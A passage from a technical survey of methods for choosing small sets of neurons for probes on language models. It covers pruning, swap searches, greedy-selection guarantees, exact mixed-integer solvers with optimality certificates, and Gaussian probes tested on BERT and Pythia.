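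Dropping one neuron per round is slow when there are thousands, so most practical versions drop many at once, judging each neuron's usefulness by the size of its weight. The best-known version is recursive feature elimination. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) developed it in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification Using Support Vector Machines* to pick genes that distinguish cancerous from normal tissue. On colon cancer data it reached 98% accuracy with four genes, compared with 86% for their baseline. *Variable selection using SVM based criteria* describes it as a backward search that removes genes in chunks because there are so many. Halving the set each round would reduce Gemma's feedforward neurons to ten in 16 rounds.

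Both shortcuts can remove the wrong neurons. When identical neurons split a weight, each has only a small share, so removing a large enough chunk could take out the whole group, even though the probe needs one of them. Dropping them one at a time would shift the weight onto the remaining ones. Ranking by weight size also ignores how much of a neuron's variance the other neurons can't explain. Dropping a neuron with a weight of 5 that correlates at 0.99 with another neuron in the probe raises the loss by only about 0.5, while dropping an independent neuron with a weight of 1 raises it by 1.0. Pruning by weight would drop the independent neuron first.

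### What pruning needs from the data

When neurons far outnumber examples, the training data don't determine the weights of the full probe. Without any one neuron, many probes can normally still classify every training example perfectly, so no single neuron appears necessary. With 2,000 examples, the first few hundred thousand deletions from Gemma's feedforward neurons would be more or less arbitrary. Ament and Gomes therefore restrict their backward algorithm to data in which no variable is an exact linear combination of the others, which rules out having more variables than examples.

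A ridge penalty makes the weights unique again, but it can remove the advantage of pruning. If the four-neuron loss includes the ridge term $\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2$, the weights are 0.36 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.56 for E and −0.25 for F. Pruning by weight then drops F first and B second, leaving A and E, the same pair that forward selection finds. Like the lasso penalty, the ridge term penalizes the large opposing weights that E and F need. Pruning therefore finds pairs like E and F only when the penalty is weak, which is safe only with plenty of examples.

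The other remedy is to shorten the list of candidates before pruning starts. A longer follow-up, *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (2021), shows that pruning a shortlist removes only irrelevant variables if the noise is small, the shortlist includes every relevant variable, and its variables are linearly independent. A mean-difference filter would often leave a relevant variable off the shortlist, since it ranks F last.

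Where pruning applies, it has stronger theoretical guarantees than forward selection. For linear regression in which few variables have nonzero true weights, Ament and Gomes prove that pruning finds exactly the relevant variables if the noise is below a threshold, which depends on the smallest nonzero true weight and on how close the variables are to being linearly dependent. The standard conditions for forward selection and matching pursuit fail once the variables are even moderately dependent, however little noise there is. In simulations with 64 examples and 64 variables, 32 of them relevant, pruning recovered the right set more often than the forward methods when the variables were strongly dependent.

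The theorem gives little assurance about a probe, because labels are much noisier than it allows. In the four-neuron example, linear regression on the labels leaves an error about 70 times the permitted size. Pruning still succeeds there, but only because the example treats the means and correlations as known. Ament and Gomes also report that as dependence increases, the fit of forward selection declines much more slowly than its ability to find the true variables. Someone building a detector may therefore lose little by using forward selection, even when the neurons it selects are a poor guide to location.

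### Swapping neurons after the search

A swap search starts with a finished support and tries exchanging one of its neurons for one outside it. It keeps any exchange that improves the fit and stops when none does. Replacing A with F in the support {A, E} raises the separation from 1.81 to 4.26, so one swap corrects forward selection's mistake. *Fast Best Subset Selection* (2018) uses this kind of search for linear regression, and *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (2020) extends it to classification.

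Whether a swap is accepted can depend on which weights the algorithm refits when it tests the swap. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* adjusts only the weights of the incoming variables during the test. In the four-neuron example with quadratic loss, E would keep its weight of 0.9 while F replaced A, and the new pair would appear to have a separation of only 1.47. The algorithm would therefore reject the swap that leads to the best pair. Refitting both weights gives the pair's full separation of 4.26 but makes the test slower.

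With ten of BERT's 768 output neurons selected, each round of single swaps involves up to 7,580 exchanges. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) saves time by checking the most promising members of the support first, instead of in index order, and stops once it has checked every member without finding an improvement.

That stopping point may not be the best set. The discussion of filters described two neurons with mean differences of 0.1 and −0.1 and a correlation of 0.99, which reach a separation of 2.0 together but only 0.01 each. If these were available alongside A and E, but F were not, no single swap would improve on the 1.81 that A and E reach, because each of the two neurons is nearly useless without the other. Swapping two neurons at once would find the pair, but when ten of 768 neurons are selected, there are nearly 13 million possible swaps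 of this kind.

Ament and Gomes combine adding and dropping. Their algorithm starts with the k variables most correlated with the target, then repeatedly adds the most useful variable outside the set and drops the least useful one in it. In the four-neuron example, it starts with A and B, adds E and drops B, then adds F and drops A. It reaches the best pair in two rounds, although the correlation filter had selected neither neuron in that pair. Because the algorithm never fits more than a few variables beyond k, it also works when neurons outnumber examples.

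### How far greedy selection can fall short

In the example, the gains grow as forward selection proceeds, from 0.81 for E at the second step to 3.45 for F at the third. If gains could only shrink as the support grew, a property called submodularity, greedy selection would always reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) extends this classical result to problems that are only partly submodular.

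Let f(L) be the separation of a set L. The submodularity ratio compares what several neurons add separately with what they add together:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,T}\ \frac{\sum_{j \in T}\left[f(L \cup \{j\}) - f(L)\right]}{f(L \cup T) - f(L)}$$

The minimum runs over every set L of neurons that forward selection chose, including the empty set, and every set T of up to k other neurons. A small ratio means that some neurons are worth far more together than their separate gains suggest. Das and Kempe prove that forward selection reaches at least a share

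$$1 - e^{-\gamma}$$

of the optimum. They state this for the share of variance that a linear regression explains, but the argument works for any score that starts at zero and never falls when a neuron joins, including separation.

The proof starts from the fact that, at any step, adding all the missing members of the best set would close the gap to the optimum. Their separate gains add up to at least γ times that gap, and there are at most k of them, so at least one would close γ/k of the gap or more. Forward selection picks a neuron that closes at least that much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction $(1-\gamma/k)^k \le e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum.

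In the four-neuron example with k = 2, the worst case is E and F, whose separate gains sum to 0.81 but whose joint gain is 4.26. This gives γ = 0.81/4.26 = 0.19, which guarantees 17% of the optimum. Forward selection attains 42%. Letting the search run past k also helps. Elenberg and colleagues show that after r steps, the exponent in the guarantee becomes −γr/k, with γ computed for the larger selection. A third neuron raises the guarantee against the best pair to 25%, though the actual result, 5.26, is better than any pair.

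The guarantee was just as pessimistic on real data. Das and Kempe tested forward selection on Boston house prices, with 15 variables, and on life expectancy across 65 countries, with 29. They kept the problems small so they could find the optimum by exhaustive search. The ratio was mostly below 0.4, which guarantees no more than about 33%, yet forward selection was optimal or close to it for every k from 2 to 8. Matching pursuit did slightly worse, the lasso worse than that, and ranking variables one at a time worst. But they measured fit on the same data they used for selection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold on new examples.

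Elenberg and colleagues extend the guarantee to logistic probes, where f is now the gain in log-likelihood over a probe with all weights set to zero. When at most 2k weights are involved, the magnitude of the log-likelihood's curvature must be at least m, a condition called restricted strong convexity, and at most M. The submodularity ratio is then at least m/M, so forward selection reaches at least $1 - e^{-m/M}$ of the optimum. They prove the same bound for matching pursuit.

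For a good probe, this bound can be close to zero. An example with predicted probability p contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. As the probe's predictions from a few neurons become more confident, the surface flattens and m shrinks. A ridge penalty keeps m above a fixed level, but the guarantee then applies to the penalized fit.

### Early uses on language models

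Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used a simpler procedure to ask how few neurons could stand in for a whole network. They trained an elastic-net probe on the output neurons of all layers and ranked the neurons by weight, following Dalvi and colleagues. They then retrained the probe on the top of the list, adding 1% of the network at a time, until its accuracy was within half a point of the full probe's. They also tried a tolerance of two points. For BERT, counting the embedding layer, there were 9,984 neurons to choose from:

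| Task | Full probe | Selected neurons | Neurons needed | With a two-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.0% | 95.9% | 400 | 250 |
| Word meaning categories | 92.1% | 92.1% | 400 | 250 |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1,000 | 600 |
| Detailed syntactic roles | 92.2% | 92.4% | 1,500 | 698 |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax takes more neurons than simpler properties of words. The tasks rank in the same order at both tolerances, but the counts are less certain, since the looser tolerance cuts the largest by more than half. The counts are also probably too high, because the procedure ranks the neurons once and never rescores them, so it can add a neuron that duplicates the information in one already in the set. Forward selection might have needed far fewer neurons.

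The counts also do not show that the information is confined to the selected neurons. When Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero without retraining, the top neurons scored 90.2% on parts of speech and random ones 28.5%. On detailed syntactic roles, the gap was much smaller, at 75.1% versus 71.1%. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a more recent study of hallucination, compares selected feedforward neurons with random ones from the same layers. It similarly finds that a few hundred random neurons recover much of the signal, and concludes that selection helps most when the probe may use very few neurons.

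Gurnee and colleagues prune iteratively with a method they call adaptive thresholding. They train an elastic-net probe on one layer's feedforward neurons, keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights, retrain on those, and repeat on a schedule of shrinking sizes. A single run gives a probe at every size on the schedule, and they recommend the method for studying a wide range of k when speed isn't critical. Some concepts need such a range, such as false statements, for which their probes did poorly with few neurons and kept improving up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%.

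Pruning started from the 1,024 neurons that passed a mean-difference filter, so a partner like F would rarely have been among the candidates.

Gurnee and colleagues did not include adaptive thresholding in their comparison of selection methods. The closest method they tested was a single round of pruning, which trains one lasso probe and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. With one neuron, its average F1 score was 0.818, compared with 0.832 for mean difference. It first scored higher than mean difference at three neurons, and at eight it scored 0.906 to mean difference's 0.890. The four-neuron example shows a similar pattern, with pruning worse than a filter at k = 1 and better at k = 2, but averages over more than 100 concepts can't show whether canceled noise also explains the measured results.

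## Finding the best k neurons by mixed-integer optimization

The lasso, forward selection and pruning can all miss the best set of k neurons without any sign that they have. Mixed-integer optimization searches for the best set directly and keeps an upper limit on how well any set could fit the training data. If the search finishes, it proves that no other set of k neurons fits better. If it runs out of time, the limit still shows how much better another set could possibly be.

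### The exact problem

Give each neuron j a variable $s_j$ that equals 1 if the neuron is in the support and 0 if it isn't. The exact probe solves

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, u_i) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2 \quad \text{with } s_j \in \{0,1\},\ \ \sum_j s_j \le k,\ \ w_j = 0 \text{ if } s_j = 0$$

where $u_i = b + \sum_j w_j h_{ij}$ is the probe's score for example i. The problem is "mixed" because the weights can be any numbers while the $s_j$ must be whole. The loss ℓ can be the negative log-likelihood, as in a logistic probe. It can also be the hinge loss of a support vector machine, $\max(0, 1 - y_i u_i)$ with labels of 1 and −1, which is zero for every example that the probe classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. The last term is the ridge penalty, and a small γ makes it strong.

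The simplest way to link $w_j$ and $s_j$ in a form that solvers can process is the "big-M" constraint $|w_j| \le M s_j$, where M limits the size of any weight. Olama, Camponogara and Kronqvist (2022), in *Sparse Convex Optimization Toolkit*, warn that too small an M can rule out the best solution, while too large an M slows the search. Both problems matter for neurons that cancel each other's noise. In the four-neuron example, E and F need weights of 4.74 and −4.26. With M = 1, their separation would appear to be only 1.61, so the solver would choose A and E, which have a separation of 1.81.

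### From one support to a limit on all the others

*Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) avoids M by separating choosing the support from fitting the weights. Let c(s) be the lowest objective value, including the ridge term, of any probe on the support s. The task is then to find the s that minimizes c(s).

For a fixed support, optimization theory allows one to replace the minimum over the weights with a maximum over a new set of variables, one number $\alpha_i$ per example:

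$$c(s) = \max_{\alpha:\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 0} \left[ R(\alpha) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_j s_j \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_{ij}\Big)^2 \right]$$

The term R(α) depends on the labels and the loss but not on the support. For a logistic probe with labels of 0 and 1, the best $\alpha_i$ is $p_i - y_i$, the probe's error on example i.

In this form, s appears only as a multiplier. For any fixed α, the expression in brackets changes linearly with s, so c(s) is the maximum of many linear functions and is therefore convex, even if one lets the $s_j$ take fractional values. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it. The slope of c at a support, measured at its best α, is

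$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_{ij}\Big)^2 = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\, g_j^2$$

where $g_j$ is the gain per unit of weight that decides when a neuron enters the lasso path and which neuron matching pursuit adds next. Fitting one probe and passing once through the activations therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every other support s′:

$$c(s') \ \ge\ c(s) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_j g_j^2\,(s'_j - s_j)$$

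Bounds of this kind are known as cuts, or cutting planes. The algorithm accumulates them:

1. Start from a support that a fast method has found. Bertsimas and colleagues use the lasso.
2. Fit the probe on that support and compute its cost and every $g_j$.
3. Add the resulting cut to the list.
4. Find the support for which the cuts allow the lowest cost. No support can cost less than this value.
5. If the value matches the lowest cost found so far, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new support.

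The algorithm must finish because a cut is exact at the support that produced it, so a support can come up twice only if it is optimal. Step 4 is an integer linear problem, which commercial solvers handle by branch and bound. They split the problem into two branches, one that includes a given neuron and one that excludes it. They then bound the objective in each branch by allowing fractional values for the remaining $s_j$, and discard any branch whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. The solver adds cuts to a single tree as it goes, instead of starting a new tree each round.

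### Two cuts on four neurons

For the quadratic loss of the four-neuron example, c(s) is minus one half of a penalized separation, which is the separation of the set less the cost of the ridge term. A lower bound on cost thus becomes a ceiling on separation. With γ = 10, the six pairs look like this:

| Pair | Penalized separation | Ceiling from the cut at A, E | Ceiling from the cut at B, F |
|---|---|---|---|
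| A, B | 0.96 | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| A, E | 1.65 | 1.65 | 9.34 |
| A, F | 0.91 | 7.00 | 1.24 |
| B, E | 1.56 | 1.74 | 8.92 |
| B, F | 0.82 | 7.09 | 0.82 |
| E, F | 2.23 | 6.99 | 8.85 |

The search starts from A and E, the pair that both the lasso and forward selection choose. At this pair, $\gamma g_j^2$ is 0.08 for A, 0.17 for B, 0.07 for E and 5.42 for F. Replacing A with F therefore gives a ceiling of 1.65 − 0.08 + 5.42 = 6.99. B and F have the highest ceiling, 7.09, so the solver fits that pair next, but its penalized separation is only 0.82. The second cut lowers the ceiling for A and F to 1.24, which leaves E and F as the most promising pair, with a penalized separation of 2.23 when fitted. Every other pair now has at least one ceiling below 2.23, so the search ends after fitting three of the six pairs.

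The lasso would have returned A and E with no warning that a better pair might exist. The first cut shows that a better pair hasn't been ruled out, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

The strength of the ridge penalty affects both the ceilings and the answer. In this example, raising γ to 100 makes the penalty ten times weaker and raises the first cut's ceiling for E and F from 7 to 66. That hardly matters with six pairs, but with thousands of neurons, such loose ceilings rule out very few candidate sets. A strong penalty tightens the ceilings but can change which neurons are best. When γ is below about 4.7, the large weights of E and F are penalized so heavily that A and E become the best pair, and the solver would correctly certify them as optimal.

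### The optimality gap

The incumbent is the best solution the solver has found so far. Its objective value is an upper bound on the optimal value, and the cuts or branches give a lower bound. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds, usually as a percentage of the incumbent's objective value. If the incumbent's value is 400 and the lower bound is 380, the gap is 5%, and no probe with k neurons can have an objective value below 380 on the same data with the same ridge term.

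That guarantee still holds if the researcher stops the run early, but it may be weak. If stopped after two fits in the example, the search would have returned A and E with a ceiling of 6.99, more than three times the true optimum. A small gap also doesn't mean that the incumbent contains the right neurons, since a completely different set might have almost the same objective value.

A large gap doesn't mean that the incumbent is bad, either. In a simulation by Bertsimas and colleagues with 1,000 variables, 30 of them relevant, the algorithm found the optimal solution quickly and spent most of its time raising the lower bound to prove that the solution was optimal. An interrupted run may therefore already have the best set, but its output doesn't show whether it does.

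### What the cutting-plane method achieved

Bertsimas and colleagues report solving problems with tens of thousands of examples and variables within minutes. Their main test on real data used gene activity in 1,145 lung cancer patients to tell two types of tumor apart. From 14,858 genes, the exact logistic classifier selected 50 and reached an AUC of 0.982, while the lasso selected 171 and reached 0.987. With the hinge loss, the exact method selected 30 genes and reached 0.975, while the lasso selected 172 and reached 0.970.

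In this comparison, cross-validation sets k separately for each method, which tends to make the lasso keep too many variables. The comparison doesn't show that the lasso's best 50 genes, after a refit, would do worse than the exact method's 50. Smaller supports reduced accuracy on some other datasets. On one breast cancer dataset, the exact logistic classifier used three variables and misclassified 6.2% of cases, while the lasso used ten and misclassified 2.7%.

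Simulations better show whether the methods select the right variables, because the relevant ones are known. *Sparse regression*, a later review by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2019), compared five methods under different levels of noise and correlation. At least 80% of the variables that the lasso-based methods selected were irrelevant. The exact method and its fractional relaxation selected the fewest irrelevant variables, and when there was little noise, that number fell to zero as the number of examples grew.

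The exact search ran faster with more data. In the 2017 simulations with 1,000 variables, when examples were scarce, the algorithm needed thousands of cuts, hit its three-minute limit and selected wrong variables. With enough examples, it needed fewer than twenty cuts and finished in seconds. This may be because the right set fits clearly better than the others when there is plenty of data, whereas with little data many sets fit about equally well and the solver has to rule out each of them.

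For independent Gaussian variables, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the true set has the lowest training error, with high probability, once the number of examples exceeds a threshold of at most

$$C\,(2+\sigma^2)\,k\,\log(p-k)$$

where p is the number of variables, σ² the noise variance and C an unspecified constant. The logarithm is encouraging for large models. With k = 10, going from 1,000 candidates to the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B less than doubles the bound. But the theorem says nothing about correlated neurons.

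Other researchers are less positive about the method's speed. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* says the method appears to need a fairly strong ridge term to work well, as the ceilings in the four-neuron example suggest. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* warns that integer solvers may take several days or run out of memory even on modestly sized problems, and that they fail when variables are highly correlated. The 2019 review itself reports that the exact method is 10 to 100 times slower than the alternatives, even with a time limit of 60 seconds for regression and 180 seconds for classification.

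### Faster searches without a certificate

The L0Learn software, which accompanies *Learning Sparse Classifiers*, handles about a million variables in times comparable to the lasso's. Instead of capping the number of neurons, it charges a fixed penalty $\lambda_0$ for every non-zero weight, and it improves one weight at a time while holding the others still. If the best new value for a weight is v, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is at most L, the algorithm (without other penalties) keeps v when

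$$|v| \ge \sqrt{2\lambda_0 / L}$$

and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

Changing one weight at a time can still miss F. In the four-neuron example, L is 1. After A and E enter, the best weight for F is −0.81 as long as E's weight stays at 0.9. With a penalty of 0.30, the threshold is 0.77, so F enters, and further rounds increase the magnitudes of E's and F's weights until both reach their ideal values. With a penalty of 0.35, the threshold is 0.84, so the algorithm stops at A and E, even though adding F and refitting E would have lowered the loss by 1.73, about five times the penalty.

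L0Learn then tries swapping neurons, which corrects some of these mistakes. To save time, it tests only the replacements for each neuron that rank highest by gradient. Testing about 5% of the variables often gave the same result as testing all of them. Because L0Learn penalizes the number of neurons rather than capping it, it can skip some values of k. To fill in a missing value, one can start from a nearby solution and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss, keeping only the k largest weights after each step.

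*Fast Sparse Classification* speeds up the swaps by computing a lower bound on the loss each candidate could achieve and rejecting the candidate if that bound is too high, before fitting its weight precisely. The method is generally two to five times faster than earlier ones. On a credit-scoring dataset with 10,000 examples and 1,917 variables, it found a 19-variable classifier in under five seconds. Each rejection shows only that one change would not help, so the final set is not proven optimal, but an integer solver can use it as a starting point.

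*Learning Sparse Classifiers* also describes an exact method called integrality generation, which at first requires only a few variables to take whole-number values, then adds more as needed. It can solve problems with about 50,000 variables in minutes when there are few examples and the solution is small.

The fractional relaxation in the 2019 review allows every $s_j$ to take any value between 0 and 1, which removes the integer search. One then ranks the neurons by $g_j^2$ at the solution of the relaxed problem. If there is a clear gap between the k-th largest value and the next, the top k neurons also solve the exact problem. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the method handles 10,000 examples and a million variables within minutes. Independent variables usually produce a clear gap, but identical neurons always tie, so the relaxation may not determine which to select when only one of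 them fits in the top k.

### Certifying solvers since 2025

In May 2025, the survey *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* described exact sparse logistic regression as less mature than exact sparse least-squares regression, with reported problem sizes in the hundreds of variables. Newer solvers can handle considerably more variables, mainly by using GPUs to compute better lower bounds.

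The big-M constraint gives poor lower bounds because fractional choices make the cap on k almost meaningless. With M = 100, a weight of 1 requires an $s_j$ of only 0.01, so a thousand neurons could have such weights while the $s_j$ add up to 10. The usual repair is to replace $w_j^2$ in the ridge term with

$$\frac{w_j^2}{s_j}$$

This makes no difference when $s_j$ is 1, but an $s_j$ of 0.01 multiplies the neuron's ridge penalty by 100. Optimization researchers call this the perspective relaxation. Standard algorithms for it solve large systems of equations, which takes too long when there are many variables.

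*Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) computes lower bounds mostly with matrix–vector multiplications, which graphics processors do well. This often took a tenth to a hundredth as long as earlier methods. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) extends the method, first used only at the start of the search, to every branch and proves that the bounds converge quickly. Its solver, OKGLM, still works through the branches one at a time.

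Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process thousands of branches together. They tested logistic regression with k = 10 on simulated variables with a correlation of 0.9, using as many examples as variables and a limit of three hours:

| Variables and examples | Gurobi (commercial solver) | OKGLM | Batched solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% gap | 70% gap | solved in 4,348 s |
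| 1,000 | 42% gap | 70% gap | solved in 474 s |
| 2,000 | 48% gap | 55% gap | solved in 161 s |
| 4,000 | 50% gap | solved in 10,361 s | solved in 80 s |
| 8,000 | 39% gap | 24% gap | solved in 94 s |
| 16,000 | 33% gap | solved in 7,790 s | solved in 101 s |

The batched solver took longest on the smallest problem, where it examined 3.8 million branches. That problem also had the fewest examples, which fits the earlier finding that scarce data makes the search slow. Adding examples may therefore speed up an exact probe more than removing candidate neurons.

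The largest test used DOROTHEA, a drug-discovery dataset with 2,300 examples and 89,989 variables. The batched solver certified the best five variables in 34 seconds and the best 45 in 37 minutes. The dataset is close in size to a realistic probing problem, since Gemma 3 4B has only about four times as many feedforward neurons as DOROTHEA has variables. But DOROTHEA's variables are binary and mostly zero, while activations are continuous and often strongly correlated, so these times may not carry over to probing.

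Researchers who want an exact solver without writing one can also use *El0ps* (2025), an open Python toolbox for problems that penalize the number of non-zero weights.

Liu and Lodi's solver can list every support whose objective value is within a chosen percentage of the optimum, which may be its most useful feature for claims about where a network encodes a concept. It discards a branch only when the branch's lower bound exceeds that limit. In the four-neuron example, the best set of three is A, E and F, with a separation of 5.26. Replacing A with B gives 5.17, less than 2% lower. A list of near-optimal supports would show that A and B are almost interchangeable, which a solver that returns only the best set would miss. If the list is too long to compute, the solver can certify the best N supports instead.

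### Exact probes on language models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues, including Bertsimas, applied the cutting-plane method to language models and called it optimal sparse probing. They ran it on the feedforward neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, one layer at a time and with k from 1 to 8. The solver chose neurons by minimizing the hinge loss with a ridge term, and the team then fitted an ordinary logistic probe to those neurons.

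To keep the computation manageable, they gave the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer and stopped it after 60 seconds. The other methods chose from 1,024 neurons. Averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each, the F1 scores on held-out data were:

| k | Mean difference | One round of lasso pruning | Exact probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
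| 2 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| Average time | 0.3 s | 7.8 s | 53 s |

With two to five neurons, the exact probe scored highest, but it beat the better of the two heuristics by at most half a point. With six or more, lasso pruning scored higher than the exact probe and took about a seventh as long.

Several features of the experiment put the exact probe at a disadvantage. It chose from a twentieth as many candidate neurons as the lasso did. Many runs reached the time limit, especially at larger k, so some of the "optimal" probes were not proven optimal. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the ridge term often has to be fairly strong for the method to converge quickly, and that the proof applies only at that strength. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much an exact search over a whole layer would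 help.

The filter also limits the proof of optimality, which covers only the neurons that pass it. In the four-neuron example, once a filter has dropped F, an exact solver would certify A and E as the best pair. In the largest Pythia model, the solver searched only 50 of the 16,384 feedforward neurons in each layer, or 0.3%. Fifty candidates form only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, few enough to try them all. Sets of eight number about 537 million, so a method that avoids enumeration becomes valuable at that size.

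An optimality certificate is most useful when a probe performs badly. If a heuristic's five neurons detect a concept poorly, the concept may need more neurons, or the heuristic may have picked the wrong five. Antverg and Belinkov raised this problem for neuron rankings, and Gurnee and colleagues present provable optimality as a solution. A completed exact search rules out a wrong choice of neurons among the candidates it covered, at least as measured by training loss.

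### The best set on a sample

The solver finds the set of neurons that minimizes training loss, which isn't always the set that works best on new text. In the k = 1 row of the table, the exact probe scored slightly below mean difference on held-out data, even though the search can't have failed, since finding the best of 50 single neurons is trivial.

Sampling noise can change which neuron is optimal. In the four-neuron example, A is better than B because its true mean difference is 1.0 and B's is 0.95. B would still have the larger mean difference in about 20% of balanced samples of 200 examples, and in about 4% of those with 1,000. In those samples, an exact solver would usually certify B as the best single neuron.

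With many candidates, some sets fit the training labels by chance, and an exact search is better than a heuristic at finding them. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* notes that plain best-subset selection overfits when the signal is only moderately weak compared with the noise, and recommends adding a ridge or lasso penalty. The ridge term can therefore improve accuracy on new data as well as speed up the solver, but the solver may need a different penalty strength to finish than the one that predicts best. A researcher can choose γ on validation data and then check whether the optimality gap closes at that value. If it closes only under a stronger penalty, the probe proven optimal is not the one that predicts best.

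## Bayesian selection of dimensions

An exact solver returns one best set of neurons, even if another set fits the data almost as well. Bayesian statistics uses probabilities to express uncertainty about which set is best. It starts with a prior distribution over the unknown quantities and updates this with data to get a posterior distribution. Two probes developed on BERT use parts of this approach, mainly for speed. After one round of training, either probe can score any subset of neurons, so greedy forward selection doesn't require a new fit for each of about 37,000 candidate sets.

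### One Gaussian per class

Most probes model the label given the activations. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues do the reverse. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activations, with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

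Here p(v) is the share of examples with value v.

To get the Gaussian for a subset of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix. This gives the same Gaussian as fitting the subset separately. In the four-neuron example, suppose every neuron averages zero when the concept is absent, and E's activation is 1. Keeping only E's mean and variance gives a 62% probability that the concept is present. Keeping the entries for both E and F gives 93% if F's activation is 0 and 16% if it is 1, because a high activation in F suggests that noise raised E's.

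A linear probe doesn't allow this. Deleting F from the ideal linear rule leaves E with a weight of 4.74, but the best weight for E alone is 0.9.

The Gaussian probe has a separate covariance matrix for each value, so the boundary between classes can curve. It can therefore use neuron H from the discussion of filters, which is near 0 without the concept and near 2 or −2 with it. The two classes have the same mean, but the Gaussian for the class with the concept is much wider.

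Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit the Gaussians on training data, then run forward selection on validation data until they have 50 neurons. They continue even when the log-likelihood falls, because adding a neuron with a few outliers can lower it while raising accuracy. Their experiments on BERT and fastText covered 36 languages and took 67 hours on one graphics card. FastText is an older system that gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. About 10 fastText dimensions held most of the available information about a grammatical property, compared with about 35 in BERT.

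### A prior on the Gaussians

A full covariance matrix for BERT's 768 output neurons has 295,296 distinct entries. With fewer examples than neurons, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the density is undefined. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues solve this with a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior, a standard prior for an unknown mean and covariance matrix. The posterior has the same form, and they use its single most probable point. Apart from a tiny correction, the covariance matrix at that point is

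$$\Sigma_v = \frac{N_v\,\hat\Sigma_v + \Lambda_0}{N_v + 2d + 4}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of examples with value v, $\hat\Sigma_v$ their sample covariance matrix, d the number of neurons, and $\Lambda_0$ a diagonal matrix of the neurons' variances. Adding $\Lambda_0$ makes the matrix invertible.

For BERT, the denominator adds 1,540 to the number of examples. This shrinks every variance, and variances that are too small make a probe overconfident. The English past tense has 9,359 training examples, so its variances are about 14% too small. The Basque partitive case has only 420, so its variances are about a fifth of those in the sample.

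The probe is therefore Bayesian only in how it estimates means and covariances. It uses a single estimate of each instead of averaging over the posterior. Averaging would replace each Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution and make the probe's predictions less confident. The probe has no prior or posterior over subsets of neurons, and it chooses neurons by ordinary forward selection.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

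Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe missed two fastText dimensions that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but whose joint distribution was not bell-shaped. They found the pair only by fitting a different distribution. For grammatical case, the probe's estimate of the available information began to fall after a certain number of neurons had been added, although extra neurons can't remove information.

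In tests by Antverg and Belinkov, the Gaussian probe was often more accurate than a linear one. For some properties, however, its accuracy declined as they added neurons and eventually fell below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Its selectivity was also lower beyond a certain number of neurons, which suggests that it memorized individual words.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined layer-output neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, separately for each concept. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0 across five datasets, close to the Gaussian value of 3. For over 90% of neurons, the cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a Gaussian one. But this comparison is insensitive to the tails, where a Gaussian probe makes its worst mistakes.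 It also considers one neuron at a time, and neurons that are individually Gaussian need not be jointly Gaussian.

The Gaussian assumption looks worse for feedforward neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) studied neurons that reappear in models trained from different random starting points. The inputs to these neurons' nonlinear function are usually negative but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects a single concept. The inputs for other neurons look roughly Gaussian. These statistics pool all kinds of text, so the distributions within one concept may be closer to Gaussian. Still, the neurons that fit the Gaussian model worst may be the most important ones to select for a sparse probe.

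### Normalized mutual information

In Latin, the Gaussian probe averaged just over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore prefer mutual information, which they estimate for whole sets of neurons. Dividing it by the label's entropy (its uncertainty before one sees any activations) gives normalized mutual information, or NMI:

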